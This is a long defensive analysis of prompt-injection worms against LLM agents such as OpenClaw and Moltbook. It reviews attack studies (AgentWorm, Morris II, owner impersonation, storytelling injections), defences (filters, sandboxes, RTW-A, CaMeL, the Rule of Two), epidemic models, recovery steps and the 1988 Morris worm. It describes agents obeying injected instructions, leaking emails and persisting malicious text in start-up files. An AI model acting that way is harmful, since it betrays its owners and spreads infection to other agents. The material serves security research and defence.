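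Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that repeated interaction can wear down a model's safety guardrails. If each attempt weakened an agent's resistance, success should rise faster than the formula predicts, but it rose more slowly for every model.

A patient attacker who learns from each refusal may still do better than one who repeats the same request. Ash refused to follow the "constitution" about half the time, but complied in every case after the participant reworded it. Rewording may have raised the odds each time, or it may have made little difference, since five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 97% of the time.

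Owners can limit the number of attempts. If the software blocks a sender after three flagged messages, an attacker with a 1% chance of getting through per message has about a 3% chance in total. This works only if the attacker can't easily come back under another name. Zenity Labs' researchers ran several accounts on Moltbook and, according to The Decoder, found its rule of one agent per human trivial to get around. A limit is more useful on a channel where the owner approves each new contact.

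Limits on a single sender don't help if the attacker writes only once to each of 10,000 agents. Even if each owner faced only a 1% risk that their agent would comply, about 100 agents would do so.

### Crude and patient attacks

Agents often resist attacks that openly claim authority. The agent in "Agents of Chaos" that wouldn't distribute a fake system update also refused when the same participant put the instructions in a picture. He then tried to get it to produce forbidden material by using fake configuration commands and made-up tags that supposedly granted special privileges. The agent refused more than 14 variations.

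Shapira and colleagues suggest that the agent responded to what the participant asked for rather than to the format or the claimed authority. They caution that other wording or a later model could give a different result. The 14 variations also relied on much the same trick, so they are weaker evidence than 14 unrelated attacks.

Other attacks in the study failed until someone found the right approach. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one succeeded. An agent called Jarvis gave a stranger emails containing sensitive information, then refused to change a bank account number in the stored messages. An agent's refusal of one request therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to the next, even from the same person.

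Before experimenting on Moltbook, Zenity Labs tested different kinds of posts in a laboratory on agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. The Decoder reports that the agents largely ignored simple prompt injections, and that posts that looked like spam dropped in the rankings. Posts that told a story about topics familiar to agents worked much better, especially when they ended with an open question. When the researchers moved to the live site, other agents began to repeat and redistribute versions of their content.

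Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes the live test as a coordinated influence campaign and says that a malicious actor could have embedded far more harmful instructions. That may be so, but these posts only got agents to open a link, so the agents may have complied partly because the request was modest and partly because of the posts' style. The researchers also used coordinated votes to make their posts visible early, so the live result doesn't show how far a good story would have spread without those votes.

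10a Labs found that harmful content on Moltbook frequently appeared within ordinary discussions of how agents work. A filter has few signs by which to recognize such content. A filter strict enough to flag every post that recommends a tool or a change of settings would also block much of the useful advice on the site.

### What a filter is still worth

The crude messages that filters catch most easily are often ones a good model would have refused anyway. The share of attacks a filter catches can therefore overstate how much harm it prevents.

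Suppose an agent receives 1,000 malicious messages in a year. Of these, 980 are crude and the agent obeys 0.5% of them, while the other 20 are carefully written and it obeys half. Without a filter, it would obey about 15 messages, 10 of them from the careful group. A filter that catches 95% of the crude messages and none of the careful ones would stop 931 messages, or 93% of the total. The agent would still obey about 10, so the filter would prevent about a third of the harm.

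These numbers are invented, and they would be very different for a weaker model. If the agent obeyed 19% of the crude messages, as one small model did with the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, it would obey about 196 messages without the filter and about 19 with it. A filter is therefore most useful to owners of small, cheap models. It protects owners of stronger models less, but still saves them the cost of processing junk.

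A filter can also slow a worm without catching every copy. When AgentWorm messaged Kimi-K2.5 directly, each infected agent had to meet more than three clean ones for the infection to grow. If every agent had a filter that caught 80% of the messages, each infected agent would have to meet more than 16. The attacker could adapt the message, and text is harder to match against a list when agents paraphrase it as they pass it on. But the filter would give owners more time to notice the worm and clean up.

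Passing a filter doesn't prove that a message is safe. Most messages that pass are harmless because most messages are, but a skilled attacker will have made sure that his passes too. An agent that asks its owner before paying an invoice should therefore still ask when the filter has found nothing wrong with the invoice.

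## Limiting the damage when a message gets through

An agent will sometimes obey a malicious message, but its owner can still limit the damage. AgentWorm, for example, had to write itself into a start-up file, get the agent to carry out the worm's task, and reach another agent. Blocking any of these steps helps, but blocking the first helps most because the other two relied on the altered file.

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on four of their five models. Without a defence, AgentWorm succeeded in 65% of trials on these models.

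### Warnings in the agent's instructions

The easiest defence to add is a written warning in the agent's start-up files. Zhang and colleagues tested three that OpenClaw users had published, each adding to the one before. The mildest tells the agent to be generally cautious, for example by asking before it takes external actions. The next adds that emails, web pages and other users' messages are data, not instructions. The strictest also forbids the agent from changing its own files when a message, web page or skill tells it to.

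| Route | No warning | General caution | Data, not instructions | Protect own files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

Each figure for a single route with a warning seems to come from only 20 trials, so the rise for skills from 65% to 75% would be a difference of two trials, which could easily be chance. The strictest warning clearly helped, but the worm still succeeded more than a third of the time, even though the warning described the attack almost exactly. In most of these failures, the model found the warning and the worm's text in the same file, gave them equal authority, and followed the worm's text because it was laid out in concrete steps. This explains why an infected agent stays infected, but not why it let the text into the file.

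### Command restrictions and sandboxes

OpenClaw also has controls that work outside the model, so a message can't disable them by persuading the model. One restricts the agent's shell commands to a short list or blocks them all. Another is a sandbox, which runs the agent's tools in a temporary container with its own files and discards the container when the session ends.

| Result of the attack | No control | Commands restricted | Sandbox |
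|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text in the start-up file | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Harmful task carried out | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Message passed on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands merely turned infected agents into carriers, even though the two controls look equally good in the bottom row. OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool that the restriction doesn't cover, so the worm could still store itself and spread.

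Even the 0% for harmful tasks may be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues say that one task, fetching orders from the attacker's website, would work with the shell disabled. In the defence test, however, the task used a command-line download program, so the restriction stopped it. A version that used the agent's own web tool would probably have succeeded.

The sandbox result is more reliable than its small number of trials suggests, because the design lets the worm edit only a copy of the start-up file. This protection depends on keeping the real file outside the sandbox. In "Agents of Chaos", each agent's instructions and memory were inside its virtual machine, so Ash could still save the link to the "constitution".

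A sandbox that discards an attacker's edits also discards useful ones, such as a correction the owner asked the agent to add to its instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well sandboxed agents did ordinary work. A sandbox also can't make an allowed channel safe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A worm like Morris II, which doesn't need a start-up file, could get out of the sandbox the same way.

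### Which controls owners use

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected all the OpenClaw configuration files they could find on GitHub. They found 104, of which 82 were usable. None of the 82 enabled the sandbox and only 3 restricted commands, but 51 required a login to connect to the agent. Among 36 backups of configurations that people had run, 29 required a login, and none enabled the sandbox or restricted commands. A login doesn't stop AgentWorm, which arrives through a channel the agent is already using.

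The sample of 36 backups is small compared with the more than 40,000 active OpenClaw instances, and owners who care about security may be less likely to publish their settings. Even if the sample were random, finding no sandbox in it would be consistent with a true sandboxing rate of up to 9.7%. The survey would also miss owners who had set up a container by other means. Still, sandboxing is evidently far from standard practice. Outside OpenClaw, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that 2 of 7 published trading systems ran model-written code directly on the host computer.

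Ready-made templates don't help much. Zhang and colleagues scanned 393 templates for an agent's personality file and found security language in 45%, mostly about keeping data private. None told the agent to protect its own configuration from other agents' instructions. (Elsewhere they say that fewer than five did.)

Some owners had tried the controls and had problems with them. One user reported that permanently approving a harmless command also approved the entire shell. Another spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and gave up. Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to ship with the sandbox on, which seems right because few owners in the survey had enabled it themselves.

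### Checking stored text when it returns

An owner can also make the start-up files read-only, but an attacker may still use the agent's memory or its check-in list. Blocking all file writing is too broad. When Zha and Wang did this on one framework, their worm could no longer persist but could still spread. Blocking messages instead stopped the spread but left the agent infected. Blocking both stopped the worm, but the agent could no longer do its normal job.

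Their proposed defence, RTW-A, is more selective. It targets a sequence of three events, which they write as

*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*,

where ≺ means "comes before". Text influenced by an attacker is written to a file *f*, the model later reads *f*, and the agent then takes a high-risk action *A*, such as running a program or messaging another agent. The events may be days apart, so a filter that looks at one message at a time can miss the connection.

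Suppose an email asks the agent to add a task to its check-in list. Once the agent has read the email, RTW-A treats the whole session as contaminated. The agent may still summarise the email, but the software blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval. If the agent saves a summary in an ordinary file, the software labels the file as tainted and later refuses to show it to the model while the agent has its full powers. A conventional program may still check the file, as long as it returns only a limited result such as an error code.

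RTW-A locks the start-up files completely while the agent is running, and the owner changes them through a separate, signed update. The model can propose new memories but can't approve them. Fixed rules check each proposal's format, source, scope, authority and expiry date, and reject anything that amounts to a standing instruction.

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of their three frameworks, where it blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They say ordinary work continued undisturbed, but they give no task completion rates and have not yet published how much the checks slow the agent. RTW-A could considerably hinder an agent that answers mail, because it restricts sending a message after reading a stranger's text. The owner would have to approve each reply or find a safe way to pass the necessary facts to a fresh session.

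They also prove that no worm can complete the sequence under RTW-A. The proof assumes that the software detects every relevant read and every high-risk action, and that its labels persist between sessions. An agent with unrestricted shell access could easily violate the first assumption. The proof also assumes that the software denies high-risk actions in a contaminated session, but the design lets a person approve them, so the guarantee no longer holds if the owner approves requests without reading them.

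### Limits on outgoing messages

When an impostor got Ash to send a defamatory warning to its whole contact list, nothing limited how many people it could email at once. The agent's software could cap the number of recipients per hour, or hold messages to new recipients until the owner approves them. The approval step wouldn't stop AgentWorm, which adds its text to ordinary replies in channels the agent already uses.

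Limits on damage should be outside the model, so that they hold even when the model is fooled. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, three models sold their whole position after a fake headline, and in a simulated market with 400 such agents, the headline caused a crash in every run. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes.

Zhang and colleagues' model of an epidemic suggests how much a limit on messages could achieve. Suppose each infected agent exposes *k* others per cycle, each exposure succeeds with probability *p*, and owners clean a share *γ* of the infected agents per cycle. Their equations imply that the worm keeps circulating if

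*kp* > *γ* / (1 − *γ*).

With AgentWorm's 63% success rate and half of the infected agents cleaned each cycle, the worm dies out if *k* is below about 1.6. At five exposures per cycle, between 37% and 58% of agents would remain infected, depending on the model they run. If owners clean only 5% per cycle, *k* would have to fall below 0.1, so the agents could hardly communicate. The calculation assumes that all agents have equally many contacts and that a cleaned agent can catch the worm again immediately, so the exact thresholds matter less than the general result that modest limits on messages can stop a worm if owners also clean up quickly.

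### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to prevent a stranger's text from determining the agent's actions at all. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into one model that plans and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which adds software that tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts fit together.

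Suppose the owner asks the agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and email the amount due to the accountant. The supplier's email also contains a buried request for last month's invoices.

1. The planning model receives the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and sends it to the accountant.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
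3. The reading model looks at the email and returns the amount. The buried request may fool it, but it has no tools and can only supply a value.
4. The interpreter labels the amount as coming from the email. Before sending it, the interpreter checks the owner's rules on where such data may go.

No step in the program sends old invoices or edits the agent's start-up file, so a request buried in the email can't make the agent do either. The supplier can still lie about the amount, and CaMeL can't detect that.

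Other tasks give the attacker more control. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the agent had to take the recipient's address from the email itself. An injected prompt couldn't change the subject or body of the outgoing message, but the address still came from an untrusted source. The interpreter had labelled the address as untrusted, so a rule could require the owner's approval before the agent used it.

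The reading model can also leak private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case where an injection makes that model quote the owner's notes in its answer, which the program then emails out. Labels on the notes let the software block the email. But an attacker who can see the full text of refused requests can still read the notes there, so an error report should name only the blocked tool.

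### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL makes agents noticeably less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carried out together. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

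Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues observed arose because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. If the supplier's email says that the amount is on a web page, and the program has no step for opening one, the task fails. An ordinary agent would open the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this kind of design can't handle tasks whose steps are set out in untrusted data. Installing a program by following a website's instructions is one such task.

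CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the first to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent correctly treated the database's contents as data, but it put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added the email to its plan.

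The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the data away from the receiving agent's planning model. In a test with 949 attacks per model, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. The extra protection lowered task completion on the maintenance tasks by only another 3.2 points. Multi-CaMeL so far covers only agents in a hierarchy, where each takes orders from one other agent, and not agents that talk as equals in a shared channel.

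### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler guideline that needs no special interpreter. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email agent that reads strangers' mail, searches the owner's inbox and sends replies has all three. Meta suggests removing one by having the agent read only mail from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For the invoice task, restricting outgoing messages is probably best, because the owner needs the agent to read the supplier's mail and already knows the accountant's address.

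The rule concerns what an agent can do, not whether it has logged in properly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential doesn't determine which actions an agent is authorised to take. An agent that reports invoice amounts doesn't need to change bank details, even if its account would allow it.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam or ordinary mistakes, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Stored text is also a problem because the rule counts properties session by session. An agent could read a hostile web page in a session without private data, save a note, and then load that note in a session that has private data and email but supposedly no untrusted input. The rule only works if the owner counts such notes as untrusted input, which Zha and Wang's labels essentially do automatically.

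### Restoring an infected agent

Deleting the malicious message doesn't clean an agent that has copied it into a start-up file, because the agent still loads that file at every session. AgentWorm's victims never removed the text on their own. Asking an infected agent to clean itself up is risky, because the attacker's instructions would be in its context as it worked.

The owner should first stop the agent and its scheduled jobs, so that the next check-in doesn't set off the harmful task again. The owner should then use a clean computer to replace any passwords and keys the agent could access. One of AgentWorm's tasks collected the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep such keys, and restoring a file doesn't make stolen keys safe again.

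The owner can then replace the start-up files with a trusted copy made before the infection. That copy has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write to, or the worm could alter it too. The latest backup may already be infected, since a carrier can go unnoticed for weeks. A conventional program can compare the current files with older versions to find when the harmful text appeared, without showing that text to a model.

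Cleaning the start-up files alone is not enough, because the instructions can also come back through skills, memories, the check-in list, scheduled jobs or a saved link to a page that the attacker controls. Zha and Wang's defence treats files from a signed copy as clean, and treats downloaded files and anything a contaminated session wrote as suspect. An owner can follow the same rule by hand, restoring everything from the trusted copy and then adding back only the later notes that are worth keeping and that a person has read. If malicious software ran outside a sandbox, it may have changed the computer itself, so reinstalling the whole system is safer.

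Zhang and colleagues reset the whole environment before each trial, but they didn't test a recovery procedure for owners. A full reset is practical when an owner has a good copy, though it loses whatever the agent has legitimately learned since the copy was made. Before restarting the agent, the owner should also remove the malicious skill or block the sender that caused the infection, and warn anyone the agent wrote to while infected. Otherwise the agent may soon receive the same message again, perhaps from an agent it infected.

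## What disconnecting from channels achieves and costs

Disconnection means stopping an agent from receiving, sending or both on one or more channels, temporarily or permanently. An agent can't obey a message it never receives, so blocking incoming messages works without having to interpret them, and careful wording doesn't help an attack get through. But disconnection also stops harmless messages, and it doesn't remove harmful instructions the agent has already stored.

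### Four degrees of disconnection

| Degree | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved senders only | Spam and attacks sent directly by strangers | Attacks that come through an approved sender |
| Receiving without sending | Leaks, and spread to other agents | Wasted tokens, biased advice, damage to the agent's own files |
| A pause on one channel | New messages on that channel, in both directions | Every other channel, and the backlog when the pause ends |
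| Full isolation | All new messages, in both directions | Harmful instructions already stored |

A list of approved senders suits an agent with few correspondents, such as one that handles invoices from a dozen suppliers. It is weaker against a worm, which often arrives from someone the victim knows. Morris II is named after the worm that spread across the Internet in November 1988. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* reports that the 1988 worm read a computer's list of trusted machines, then tried to enter those machines because such trust was often mutual. An infected agent that can read its owner's contacts has a similar list. An approved sender may also forward a stranger's text in good faith.

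An agent can't easily receive information without also sending some, because opening a web page sends a request to the site, and that request can carry private data. OpenAI addressed this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it announced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting lets ChatGPT browse only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also limits or turns off file downloads, live connections to other services, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user.

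Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from getting out, but it doesn't block incoming prompt injections. Willison (2026), who thinks the feature looks really good, quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in a saved page or an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, and it gives no figures for attacks prevented or work lost. Turning it on leaves a user with something closer to a chat assistant than an agent, though organisations can reduce the restrictions by choosing which apps and which actions within them stay available. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, developers can restrict internet access to a list of domains, which is roughly an approved-senders list for the web.

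Pausing one channel makes sense when the trouble is confined to it, as with a flood of malicious posts on Moltbook. It fails if the attack has another way in. In 1988, staff at Purdue University found that the Morris worm had reinfected machines after they had repaired the mail program, because it could also enter through a different program. Likewise, pausing a chat channel would not stop colleagues from passing around a poisoned file. Mail servers usually keep trying to deliver for several days, so when a pause on email ends, an agent may receive everything it missed at once.

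Full isolation cuts every channel, but many agents can't work without a connection. If the model runs on a company's servers, an isolated agent can't reach it, so isolation amounts to switching the agent off. If the model runs locally, or the owner leaves that one connection open, an infected agent keeps loading the harmful text at every session. It can't fetch new orders or send out what it collects, but it can still damage files or waste computing power. Machines that share an isolated network can also keep infecting one another. For example, any copy of the 1988 worm that ran for more than 12 hours erased its record of the machines it had marked as infected or immune, and could then attack them all again.

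### Cohen's argument for isolation

Cohen's proof about virus detection left open whether some systems could be safe without a detector. He identified three properties that let a virus spread, and an ordinary agent has all of them:

- **Sharing:** information can pass from one user or system to another.
- **Transitivity:** whoever receives information can pass it on.
- **General interpretation:** a system can treat the information it receives as instructions.

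Suppose Ana's agent can write to Ben's, and Ben's can write to Carla's. Harmful text from Ana's agent can reach Carla's without a direct link, because Ben's agent may obey the text and pass it on. Longer chains work the same way, so an infection could reach every agent that any chain of contacts connects to the first. An owner who approves only two senders is therefore still exposed to everyone those two hear from.

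Cohen (1984) called isolation the only policy that was provably safe at the time. In 1987, Cohen concluded that only three kinds of system could potentially be protected: those with no sharing, those without general interpretation, and those that limit both sharing and transitivity.

Removing general interpretation would reduce an agent to something like an ordinary mail program. CaMeL removes it partly, by keeping strangers' text away from the model that plans. If transitivity were limited, an agent could, for example, use a stranger's email, but the email could not influence what the agent sends to a third party.

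Cohen considered limits on transitivity promising, but he found that enforcing them exactly is intractable and that approximate limits generally make a system less usable over time. The same could happen to an agent. If a model reads ten emails and writes a summary, the software can't determine which email influenced which sentence, so it has to treat the whole summary, and any later note that draws on it, as influenced by all ten. After a few months, most of the agent's files could be unusable for anything important.

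Cohen's argument covers what an infection could reach but doesn't estimate how likely it is to get there. Spread is uncertain in practice because real agents refuse some requests, garble others and are sometimes cleaned. An owner who can accept some risk needs to know how much a partial disconnection reduces it. Cohen's case for isolation also assumes that the system is uninfected when it is cut off.

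### Fewer contacts and faster clean-up

The epidemic model by Zhang and colleagues, which gave the threshold in the discussion of message limits, can also estimate this. As before, *k* is the number of contacts each infected agent makes per cycle, *p* is the success rate, and *γ* is the share of infected agents cleaned per cycle.

While infections are still rare, each infected agent turns into 1 + *kp* infected agents in a cycle, and a share 1 − *γ* of them escape the clean-up. The infection therefore grows if

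(1 + *kp*)(1 − *γ*) > 1,

which is the same as *kp* > *γ* / (1 − *γ*).

Growth slows as more of the agents that a worm reaches already have it. In the long run, the infected share of the population settles at

1 − ln(1/(1 − *γ*)) / ln(1 + *kp*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula with *p* = 40%, AgentWorm's success rate against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model in the experiment.

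| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | 5 contacts per cycle | 2 contacts | 1 contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 91% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 62% | 34% |
| 30% | 68% | 39% | 0% |
| 50% | 37% | 0% | 0% |

Cutting contacts by four fifths barely helps when clean-up is slow. If owners clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, an agent stays infected for about 20 cycles on average. Even with one contact per cycle, it meets about 20 others in that time, enough to infect about eight if they are all clean. If owners clean half per cycle, an agent stays infected for two cycles on average, and with one contact per cycle it infects fewer than one other on average.

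Fast clean-up alone isn't enough either, since 37% of agents remain infected at five contacts per cycle. But in Zhang and colleagues' curves, the infection dies out at one contact per cycle and 50% clean-up, even at AgentWorm's overall success rate of 63%. They nevertheless conclude that only controls that keep the worm from persisting, such as a sandbox, can reliably contain it. They also say that the infection persists at two or more contacts, but the table shows that this doesn't hold at Kimi-K2.5's lower success rate.

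Disconnection also slows an outbreak, which the long-run figures don't show. With 5% clean-up and five contacts, the number of infected agents at first grows 2.85-fold per cycle, so one infected agent becomes 1,000 in about 7 cycles. With one contact, it grows 1.33-fold and takes about 24 cycles to reach 1,000. A temporary cut could therefore be very useful if owners use the extra 17 cycles to clean agents and turn on sandboxes, but if they do nothing, it only delays the outbreak.

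Isolating every agent stops new infections at once, but with 5% clean-up the number of infected agents takes more than 13 cycles to halve. With no clean-up, the number doesn't fall, and the worm starts spreading again when the agents reconnect.

How realistic the bottom row is depends heavily on how long a cycle lasts, which the model doesn't specify. If a cycle is a day, cleaning half of all infected agents each cycle would be demanding but possible for a well-run company. If it is the half hour between OpenClaw's check-ins, owners would have to find and clean half of them every half hour, including overnight. Carriers show few symptoms, so without automatic monitoring the outcome would probably be closer to the top row.

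### Where the model is too simple

Zhang and colleagues assume that all agents have the same number of contacts and are equally likely to meet any other agent. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, by contrast, a small minority of infected assistants caused most of the transmissions. Suppose 90 agents have one contact each per cycle and 10 have 41 each. The average is still five, but limiting the 10 busiest agents to one contact each would remove 400 of the 500 contacts without affecting the other 90 agents. An administrator who disconnected 10 agents at random would mostly pick ones with a single contact and achieve little.

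Contacts also tend to cluster. Agents in one office may write mostly to each other, so a worm soon runs out of uninfected agents there and depends on a few links to reach the next office. Cutting those links could contain the worm while most of the work continues. The model leaves out clustering, so it can't show this benefit.

An administrator may need to cut fewer links if a worm weakens at every hop. *Connections Get You Everywhere, but Slowly*, from the American Physical Society, describes simulations in which a path counts as useless once it becomes too long. One network stayed mostly connected after losing 60% of its links, but when overly long paths were excluded, it broke up after losing only 30%. López, one of the researchers, suggests that the effect could matter for epidemics. The simulations weren't about agents, but AgentWorm's direct messages did weaken from hop to hop. Longer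 paths would hinder a worm less if it spread through links or skills instead of direct messages.

Treating all agents as identical also ignores differences in how easily agents on different models are infected. If owners clean half of the infected agents per cycle, a limit of two contacts would stop AgentWorm among agents that run on Kimi-K2.5. Among agents on Minimax-M2.5, where the worm succeeded in 84% of trials, the same limit would leave about 30% infected. An administrator who can restrict only some agents should therefore consider which models the agents use as well as how busy they are.

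The model's most pessimistic assumption is perhaps that a cleaned agent is as easy to infect as before. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reports that once a site had repaired the flaws the 1988 worm used, the worm couldn't reinfect the site's computers unless it was still on another computer they trusted. An owner who blocks the malicious skill or turns on the sandbox while cleaning an agent gives it similar protection. If enough owners do this, the worm runs out of agents to infect, and even slow clean-up will end the outbreak. An owner who only deletes the harmful text leaves the agent as easy to infect as before, as the model assumes.

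### The disconnections of 1988

A worm written by the Cornell student Robert T. Morris started spreading on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the Internet linked about 60,000 computers, mainly at universities, government agencies and research companies. It reached fewer than 5% of them, according to Spafford, but it overloaded many of those it reached, and administrators feared that it was also altering or destroying files. Many sites disconnected, which was reasonable given what they knew.

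By noon the next day, the research institute SRI had shut down more than 120 machines in one of its centres. It found that between a third and a half of them were infected. Shortly before noon, the Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between Arpanet, a research network, and Milnet, a military one. They stayed closed for nearly 24 hours.

Fixes for the worm had to be sent over the same network it was spreading through. Less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, a group at Berkeley had sent mailing lists and newsgroups interim steps to stop it, including a first repair for the mail program. Spafford writes that systems which had disconnected to "quarantine" themselves hampered the spread of this advice. His own warning, sent at 8:18 a.m., reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. In Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20*, Eric Allman, who wrote the mail program, recalls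 that people disconnected out of fear and so lost their main means of communication. He blames this for the slow recovery.

But disconnection was only one cause of delay. An anonymous warning with three instructions for stopping the worm took well over 24 hours to spread, which Spafford attributes to overloaded machines and networks. A mail error kept one explanation from leaving Purdue, and a set of repairs arrived corrupted. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that repairing the mail program wasn't enough, but nobody had publicised it. The chronology therefore can't show how many hours the disconnections added. It also has no count of the sites that escaped infection by cutting their links in time, though there were probably some.

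Berkeley was more selective. Its researchers identified two of the worm's routes before midnight and began shutting off other network services as a precaution, but they stayed in touch with other sites and had advice to share by morning. The University of Pennsylvania didn't need to disconnect, because none of its machines was susceptible to the worm, which attacked them 210 times in 12 hours.

Pennsylvania's experience fits one of the lessons that *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) drew from the worm. As Reynolds summarises them, defences belong on individual computers rather than in the network, connectivity was important, and the cure shouldn't be worse than the disease. Eichin and Rochlis had relied on the network to work on the cure at MIT, so they saw the harm of disconnection more clearly than an administrator whose machines avoided infection because their link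 was closed.

Some sites stayed disconnected for much longer than the danger seemed to justify. The worm was gone from most computers within 72 hours, and most machines had reconnected by 8 November. More than three weeks after the attack, some sites were still offline because of doubts about their security, and a few never reconnected. Monitors recorded infection attempts until early December, but these posed little risk to repaired machines.

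One lesson of the 1988 worm for an agent's owner is to keep a second way to receive warnings. Many administrators first heard about the worm from newspapers or television, and Spafford called for ways to share information outside the network. The telephone helped, although Eichin and Rochlis noted that it was hard to know whether a late-night caller really was from MIT. For an agent, a useful warning might include the name of a malicious skill or news of a security update to its framework. The owner can check the developers' website on another device and install any update by hand while the agent stays disconnected.

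The comparison is weaker when no single repair exists. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team that built an adaptive computer worm, told AFP in an interview carried by The Standard that defenders would have to anticipate every weakness such a worm might find. News of one repair then helps less, so isolation may be more useful. Agents that obey malicious instructions in text pose a similar problem, because developers can't repair a model's judgement as completely as Berkeley repaired the mail program. Developers can still publish the names of known malicious skills, which would stop at least the copies that use those names.

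### Lost work and weaker cooperation

How much an agent loses by being disconnected depends first on its job. An agent that tidies files on one computer may hardly need outside channels, but a shop's agent can't do its job if it can't receive messages from new customers.

The agent in the discussion of filters receives 200 emails a day, and its filter misses one malicious email every 100 days. If the agent obeys half of the malicious emails that get through, it does something harmful about once every 200 days, so shutting off email permanently would prevent one harmful action for every 40,000 emails lost. If 10 malicious emails a day got past the filter during an outbreak, the agent would do something harmful about five times a day, and a pause would prevent one harmful action for every 40 ordinary emails delayed. These numbers are invented, and a harmful action may be trivial or ruinous,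 but the difference is large enough that a short pause during an attack can be sensible for an owner who would be foolish to give up email permanently.

Disconnection is least disruptive before an agent has any work to do. Papernot recommends that developers keep new AI models off the internet during development and testing, until they understand the models' behaviour better. At that stage no customers depend on the models, and while the models are offline their mistakes can't reach anyone else's systems.

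Agents that work together lose more by disconnecting, because each relies on what the others send. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated agents working toward shared goals after an attacker had compromised one of them. They tested general safety instructions and "vaccines", which gave agents false memories of having handled malicious messages safely. These defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions and how often agents carried them out, but tended to make the agents worse at collaborating.

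This is indirect evidence about disconnection, since the agents could still message each other. The defences made them warier, and an agent that is wary of strangers' commands may also hesitate over a colleague's reasonable request. Cutting the channel would stop that request from arriving, so it should hinder the agents at least as much whenever they need each other's help. It might hinder them less than general wariness does if the owner cuts only links they don't need for their work.

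Later writers use the study's title more broadly. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) applies "multi-agent security tax" to stronger controls on coordination and to monitoring, and says researchers have observed the loss of efficiency. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes "fundamental tradeoffs" between security, performance and coordination in its definition of the field. "Fundamental" seems too strong to apply to every case. Multi-CaMeL, for example, made cooperating agents safer with only a small further drop in completed tasks. The survey's other claim is better supported: it is still an open problem to secure large-scale coordination without assuming trusted agents or tightly controlled channels, both of which a list of approved senders requires.

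### Keeping the owner's line open

Owners often give an OpenClaw agent its orders through the same messaging apps that strangers use. An owner who closes such a channel may no longer be able to correct the agent or tell it to stop. If the agent is already infected, it could then keep following the attacker's instructions without receiving any from its owner. The owner should therefore stop the agent before closing the channel, or at least make sure they have direct access to the computer it runs on.

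If the software blocks every outgoing message, the agent also can't report a suspicious change in its files. The software can make an exception for one address that belongs to the owner and that the agent can't change. An infected agent could still send its owner false reassurance or a link to the attacker's page. Alerts that a conventional program generates from the agent's logs would be more reliable.

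Other people need to know about the disconnection too. On 29 November 1988, after an intruder broke into a machine on Milnet, the authorities cut Milnet's links with Arpanet again. The Defense Communications Agency described this as a test, and Spafford reports 48 hours of considerable confusion and rumour. A shop whose agent stops answering could put a notice with a telephone number on its website, so that customers don't keep writing or assume it has closed.

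### Reconnecting

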